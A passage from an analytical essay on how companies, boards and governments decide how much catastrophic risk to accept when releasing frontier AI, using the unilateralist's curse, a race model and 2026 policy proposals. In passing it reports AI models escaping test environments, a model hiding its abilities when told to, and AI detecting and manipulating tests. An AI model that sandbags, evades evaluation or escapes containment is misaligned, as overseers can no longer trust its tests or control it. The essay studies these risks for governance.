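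The last row has the opposite bias. When any one actor can block an action, the most cautious or pessimistic actor decides for everyone. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council, for example, can block a resolution with its veto. If a release needed the consent of all five directors' companies, the industry's risk tolerance would fall to 0.10%. But if a pause needs everyone's consent, the boldest company can block it by carrying on.

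Another objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favor their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember than failed defiance. They add that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. These replies don't settle the historical question, but leaking documents is a poor guide to releasing AI that could cause a catastrophe.

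A vote also requires deciding who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three actors able to take an action favor it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. Counting only those able to act may also favor companies willing to take more risk, since a company that stopped building frontier models because it thought them too dangerous would lose its vote.

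### When caution costs a company its lead

The curse arises even among people who care only about the common good. Companies also want to beat their rivals, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this competition affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

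Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it about ε × s × e/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when:

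s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win and therefore less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause a disaster, so each has less reason to be careful.

The table shows the chance of a disaster when μ = 2, which means capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety does.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
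|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 18.8% | 44.4% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 22.9% | 45.2% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is more likely with five teams than with two, and more likely the more teams know about each other's capabilities. The second result surprised the researchers. When all capabilities are public, a team that is barely ahead has to give up most of its safety to stay ahead. If teams consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

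However, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than taking shortcuts. In that case, only weak teams take shortcuts, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

The model leaves out differences in risk tolerance, but they are easy to add. Suppose two teams draw their capabilities from the same range, with μ = 2, but the bolder team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the more cautious one chooses 0.8. The bolder team wins about 64% of the time. The chance of disaster is then 39%, compared with 35% if each team were equally likely to win. People who accept more risk would therefore tend to make the decisions, even if competition didn't change anyone's attitude.

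### Does the model fit 2026?

The American companies are close together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November essay that they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). They can test one another's public models, so they know roughly where they stand, though they know less about models their rivals haven't released. That puts them nearer the bottom row of the table than the top.

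The race model's single finish line fits less well, because companies release new AI models several times a year and one that falls behind can catch up. The race model also counts only the winner's safety, so it may understate the danger. A company in third place could cause a disaster too, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported AI models escaping their test environments. Finally, the race model assumes the same level of enmity between every pair of teams. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, so he presumably minds losing to another American company less than losing to one of those states.

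The companies have also been more careful than teams in a desperate race would be. Anthropic, for example, chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) attributes such restraint to a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei writes that those companies then become more interested in the practices, though he is a chief executive describing his own company's influence. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race in September, and in the model, too, a team with a comfortable lead chooses more safety. The six-week delay is therefore weak evidence that competition no longer discourages caution.

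### Proposals to slow down together

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but does not ask for a slowdown now.

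Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. If that is right, tools for checking on rivals won't be enough without penalties for defecting. But some companies may be willing to slow down if they can be sure the others will, and reliable checks might be enough for them.

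In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and within hours the leaders of the other biggest AI companies backed him. On September 29 six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Better internal controls may reduce each company's errors, but the company most willing to take risks can still decide for everyone by releasing a system the others would withhold.

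Amodei's November plan would change that by law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a model could not cross without matching safeguards. Parekh calls these powers together "something close to a license to train". Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait. A company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors, but they would all keep roughly the same positions if every company had to wait.

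An outside approver could greatly weaken the curse. Suppose an agency has to approve a model before any of the five companies can release it, and the agency wrongly approves 10% of harmful models, independently of the companies' mistakes. The chance of a harmful release then falls from 41% to about 4%. The benefit would be much smaller if the agency relied on the companies' own tests and missed the same problems they did.

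On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that the proposal didn't specify a role for government or any enforcement. Others want much more than either plan. After OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that a "unilateral temporary pause" wasn't enough. He said governments should stop companies from creating superhuman autonomous systems (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

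### Regulatory capture and the case against company control

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulation would serve the companies it is supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but that don't suit the many small custom models businesses use. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. How much this counts against the plan depends on which models the law covers, and Amodei is proposing it for frontier models. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, because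 people can download and modify them until few safeguards remain.

In the race model, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Driving out smaller competitors might therefore reduce the danger in the model, but it would also leave the remaining companies with more power, a drawback the model doesn't include.

Some people who want regulation share the worry about capture. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticizes Trump for opposing regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. They object to who writes the rules, and Congress could address that by designing the thresholds without the companies.

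The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra prompted the most direct argument for taking the choice away from companies. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) says OpenAI probably decided correctly but that no private company should make such decisions. Some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and companies that are behind have an even stronger incentive to ignore safety concerns. Jackson also distrusts OpenAI in particular, because it repeatedly failed to contain its models and was slow to tell Australian officials about a breach. OpenAI's restraint is some evidence that a company can resist commercial pressure, but the curse implies that people are still at risk if four companies are careful and a fifth is not.

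### Whose tolerance would a government apply?

An official in the agency would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Neither Amodei's principles nor OpenAI's proposal sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so the outcome would depend on that official's risk tolerance, as it does when a chief executive decides alone. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Such a process could make the official explain her decision, but two officials could follow it and reach different answers.

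She might be cautious because the public would blame her for a disaster she had approved, while few people would notice the benefits lost if she blocked a model. But she might also lean towards approval, because Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and American officials fear losing the lead to China. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

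The answer could also change with each election. According to Nolan, US officials had already delayed or restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI by July 2026, under an administration whose adviser now opposes Amodei's plan. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Congress could write a numerical limit into law so that the limit wouldn't depend on who runs the agency, but it would have to choose the number, which isn't in the American polls.

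Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas. If a company didn't want to make separate versions for different states, the strictest large state could in effect set the limit for the whole country. Between countries, the most permissive government would have the advantage. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the nation with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it, and people elsewhere have no part in its decision.

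## Which procedures help a group that disagrees about risk?

Government officials, chief executives and boards can all struggle to decide how much risk to accept, under any rules. Several procedures can help, but each deals with only some kinds of disagreement. The five directors in the example already accept the safety team's risk estimate, so a better way of estimating risk would not help them. It could help a real board, whose members probably disagree about the estimate as well as about how much risk to accept.

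### Private estimates and the Delphi method

If a chief executive opens a meeting by putting a model's risk at 0.1%, a director who had 1% in mind may lower her figure or keep quiet. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. Experts write down their estimates privately, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers and reasons, and revise their own, usually over several rounds.

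A systematic review of the experiments found that in 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than the combined answers of people who never interacted, while they did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with groups that simply talked, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Laboratory versions of Delphi often differ from the original, which makes it hard to generalize from these results.

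Discussion can also improve estimates if people form their own first. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), averaging the answers agreed on by four small groups gave a more accurate result than averaging 5,180 people's private first estimates. But discussion doesn't always help. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) reanalyzed four earlier experiments and found that the benefit depends partly on how the first estimates are spread around the truth, which a board can't know in advance.

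The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines both approaches. As *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes it, experts first privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then discuss the results and privately revise their estimates, which an organizer averages, so the experts don't have to agree.

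Researchers have begun to use this protocol for AI. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how an AI model's score on a test would change the risk of particular attacks. One ransomware scenario had ten risk factors and five levels of ability, so each expert gave 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. Between the two rounds, they discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters. A board could use a risk model like this to turn a test result into a rough probability of harm, though nine experts are a small sample and may all overlook the same danger.

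Experts may still disagree about the largest risks after a structured exchange of views. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years. On average, they put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities if companies and governments took no extra precautions. But they still differed sharply about catastrophic outcomes after seeing one another's answers and reasons, much as the forecasters did after eight weeks of argument.

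Some of them may have pictured different events, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe. So a board should define the harm before asking for private estimates.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Private estimates show that people disagree, but someone still has to make the case against the majority. Many organizations assign a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan regardless of their own opinion. According to a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk, this leads to better decisions than relying on an expert's plan with no critic.

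Another common method is dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan and a counterplan based on opposite assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared it with devil's advocacy in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

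A sincere dissenter seems to be more useful than an assigned one. The magazine Spirituality & Health (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed compensation for an injured person with three other group members, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high payment, either as a seemingly sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, using the same arguments in both cases. The devil's advocate seemed to make people think of more support for their original view instead of considering alternatives.

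Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps a group to know what its devil's advocate really thinks. The advocate held the assigned view in one version and disagreed with it in another, and in a third the group didn't know the advocate's view. Groups with a sincere dissenter instead of an assigned advocate produced more and better solutions than groups in any of the three versions.

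A company that wants sincere dissent can appoint people who already have doubts, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Paul Christiano, since it can't assign someone to be sincere. Such a person could notice a failure the safety team had missed, or persuade colleagues to consider a harm they had left out. But the experiments measured people's ideas and solutions, not whether they accepted the right amount of risk.

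### Separate votes on the estimate and the limit

A board could ask its members two separate questions, "How likely is the harm?" and "What is the highest probability of harm we should accept?" OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group answers both at once when it judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An adviser who says no may think the risk is high or may want a stricter limit, and these two reasons call for different responses. Saeri and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their Delphi study. Disagreements about who is vulnerable to AI risks were mostly about facts, so better evidence could in principle settle them, but disagreements about who should be responsible were mostly about values.

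The best-known trial of this separation took place in Denver in the 1970s, when the police wanted a bullet with more stopping power and critics objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side had its own ballistics experts. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked officials and community representatives how much weight to give stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. Separately, medical and firearms experts rated the available bullets on all three. Hammond and Adelman combined the weights with the ratings and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one without injuring them more severely. The city council accepted it.

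This is one case with no comparison group, and it ended well partly because a better bullet existed. A board deciding whether to release an AI system may have no option that satisfies everyone.

Separate votes can also reverse a decision, as in the discursive dilemma. Suppose the five directors no longer share an estimate.

| k | Highest risk the director accepts | Director's own estimate | Vote on the release |
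|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1.97% | 2.5% | hold |
| 1 | about 0.99% | 1.2% | hold |
| 2 | about 0.50% | 0.4% | release |
| 5 | about 0.20% | 0.3% | hold |
| 10 | about 0.10% | 0.05% | release |

In a direct vote, the board decides three to two to hold the model back. But if it uses the directors' median risk estimate (0.4%) and median risk limit (0.50%), it releases the model, because the estimate is below the limit. A direct vote also wouldn't show that the two most risk-tolerant directors want to hold the model back only because their estimates are high, so more testing might change their votes.

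A director who knows the limit can exaggerate her estimate to get the result she wants. The board could make this harder by taking its estimate from experts who have no vote on the release.

### Limits fixed in advance

The board could also set its limit months before it has a model to release. At that point nobody knows which product the limit will block, how much money it will cost, or which rival will benefit. Directors with different tolerances would still have to bargain, but with less commercial pressure.

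Company safety policies are the best test of whether such limits last. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI once ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it began to permit releasing more dangerous models if they had adequate safeguards. It also allowed itself to relax them if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so included announcing the change, staying more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

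The limit on Critical models, which required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards, first applied in 2026, to Astra. OpenAI paused training, then restarted its largest training run on August 28 under new security requirements. It's hard to tell how much of the pause was due to the limit, since the pause followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also wrote the new requirements itself and judged whether it had met them. Most of the framework it was then rewriting dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

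In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before ever having to act on it. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old policy had already allowed weaker safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the commitment makes a dangerous release more likely. They still think honesty is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow, and point out that Anthropic didn't weaken the protections it already had.

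Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the situation behind the change, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, has "not yet arisen".

In the five-director example, a rival's release can change a director's vote without changing her tolerance for risk. Suppose a rival's model will create a 1% chance of catastrophe whatever the board does, and releasing the board's own model would raise the total to 1.2%. That total is above the risk-neutral director's limit of 0.99%. But she would vote to release, because holding is now worth −100 to her, given the 1% risk that remains, while releasing is worth about −21. If every company made the same calculation, each could keep adding a little more risk.

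Under Anthropic's new policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's risk report when a decision relies partly on this kind of comparison. That requires more people to agree to the exception, though they could all accept the same argument.

Changes to these policies can be hard to notice. Louis Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. About 75% of the 306 important changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, although the companies also added 173 new commitments. When companies published accounts of their revisions, 64% of the important changes were missing or described only in general terms. Companies were less likely to clearly disclose weaker commitments than stronger ones. For example, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that mentioned doubling the pace of AI research with one that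 gave no number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu coded the changes with help from language models, and no other person independently checked the coding. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully disclosed a change, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that most changes weakened commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

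A company could make its limits more durable by applying any relaxation only to models it hasn't begun to train, or by requiring an outside body to approve the change. Zhu recommends that companies list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. California law has required large developers to explain important revisions since January 2026. Disclosure was no better after the law took effect, but there were few revisions to compare.

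Even a permanent capability limit wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that many frameworks don't explicitly connect capabilities to their possible real-world effects. All five directors could agree to withhold any model that can attack well-defended computers without human help, then split three to two over a less capable model with a 0.4% risk of harm. To settle that disagreement in advance, they would need a limit on the probability of harm and a credible way to estimate that probability.

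### What a pilot release can achieve

A pilot release could give both sides something they prefer to the original choice, as the new bullet did in Denver. The five directors would vote three to two to release the model with a 0.4% risk. Suppose they first release it to a small group for a few months, and this pilot catches 80% of fatal flaws before the flaws do serious harm.

Out of 100,000 such models, 400 would have a fatal flaw. The pilot would catch 320 of these and miss 80. If all 99,600 sound models pass, 80 of the 99,680 passing models are flawed, so passing lowers the risk to about 0.08%. That is below the most cautious director's tolerance of 0.10%.

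| k | Value of releasing without a pilot | Value of releasing after the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +79.8 | +95.9 |
| 1 | +59.6 | +91.9 |
| 2 | +19.4 | +83.8 |
| 5 | −100.4 | +59.5 |
| 10 | −296.8 | +19.2 |

The vote changes from 3–2 to unanimous, though nobody's attitude to risk has changed. All five would also agree to start the pilot, because the plan as a whole has only a 0.08% chance of ending in catastrophe. The table leaves out the few months of benefits that the boldest directors give up. But the pilot must catch about half of all fatal flaws to win over the director with k = 5, and about 75% to win over the director with k = 10.

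A pilot needs about 1.6 million conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a flaw that appears once in a million. The flaws it detects also depend on who uses the model. Trusted users, such as the organizations that received Mythos Preview, can discover that a model goes beyond its instructions, but they reveal less about what criminals would do with it.

Some flaws could cause the catastrophe during the pilot. If 30% of fatal flaws would do so as soon as anyone used the model, and the pilot caught 80% of the rest, the whole plan would carry a risk of about 0.18%. The director with k = 5 would still agree to start, but the most cautious director would refuse. For a model that could escape its developers' control on first use, even internal testing might be too dangerous.

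A model might also behave well only during what appear to be tests. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and OpenAI had found that Astra could hide its abilities when told to. If half of all fatal flaws stayed hidden in this way, the pilot would catch 40% of them instead of 80%. Passing would lower the risk to 0.24%, and the vote would return to three to two. If the directors still believed the 80% figure, they would vote unanimously for release because they had underestimated the risk.

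A pilot helps only if the company can still withdraw the model, so it can't give testers the weights. It can run the pilot on its own servers before publishing the weights, but such a pilot won't show what people could do after removing the safeguards.

### Giving outsiders a voice

All these procedures can leave the choice to people inside the company. A citizens' panel brings in randomly chosen members of the public, who hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups and give their opinions or recommendations. Because outsiders bear much of the risk, they have a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable than to estimate the probability of harm, which requires technical knowledge.

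Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues found that discussion did not routinely or strongly push small groups toward an extreme. They examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss public issues with one another. Balanced briefing materials and trained moderators may help explain why the results differ from those of older experiments. The finding is encouraging for a panel, but the polls dealt mostly with public policy, not with whether to accept a 0.2% or a 0.5% chance of disaster.

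Panels can influence major decisions when a government agrees to act on their advice. In Ireland, a panel of 99 citizens considered the country's abortion ban in 2016 and 2017 and recommended ending it. The government then held a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters agreed. In France, by contrast, the government weakened or dropped many of the proposals from a climate convention of 150 citizens.

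AI companies have consulted the public on narrower questions than whether to release a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot's behavior, and Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow the results. Asking a panel about each release would be slow and could reveal dangerous details. A panel could instead decide each year how much risk of a specified harm to accept for a specified gain, leaving experts to judge whether each model stayed within that limit. However, a panel from one country wouldn't represent everyone a release could hurt.

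Reserved board seats would give outsiders a vote on each decision. The best evidence comes from Germany, where many companies must give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A 1994 reform ended this requirement for some newly founded companies but kept it for older ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Employee seats didn't raise wages, but they increased investment in buildings and equipment. Employees are not outsiders to the company, and the study didn't measure how much danger companies imposed on the public. Still, the results suggest that people who hold a minority of seats may not gain what others expect them to.

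In the five-director example, if an outsider with k = 10 joins the board and release still requires a majority, the model needs four votes out of six. The board's tolerance then falls from 0.50% to 0.20%, so it does not release the model with a 0.4% risk. But if the chair can break a three-to-three tie in favor of release, the tolerance stays at 0.50%. The tolerance also stays at 0.50% if the outsider is risk-neutral, so a company that chose its own outsider could fill the seat without becoming more cautious.
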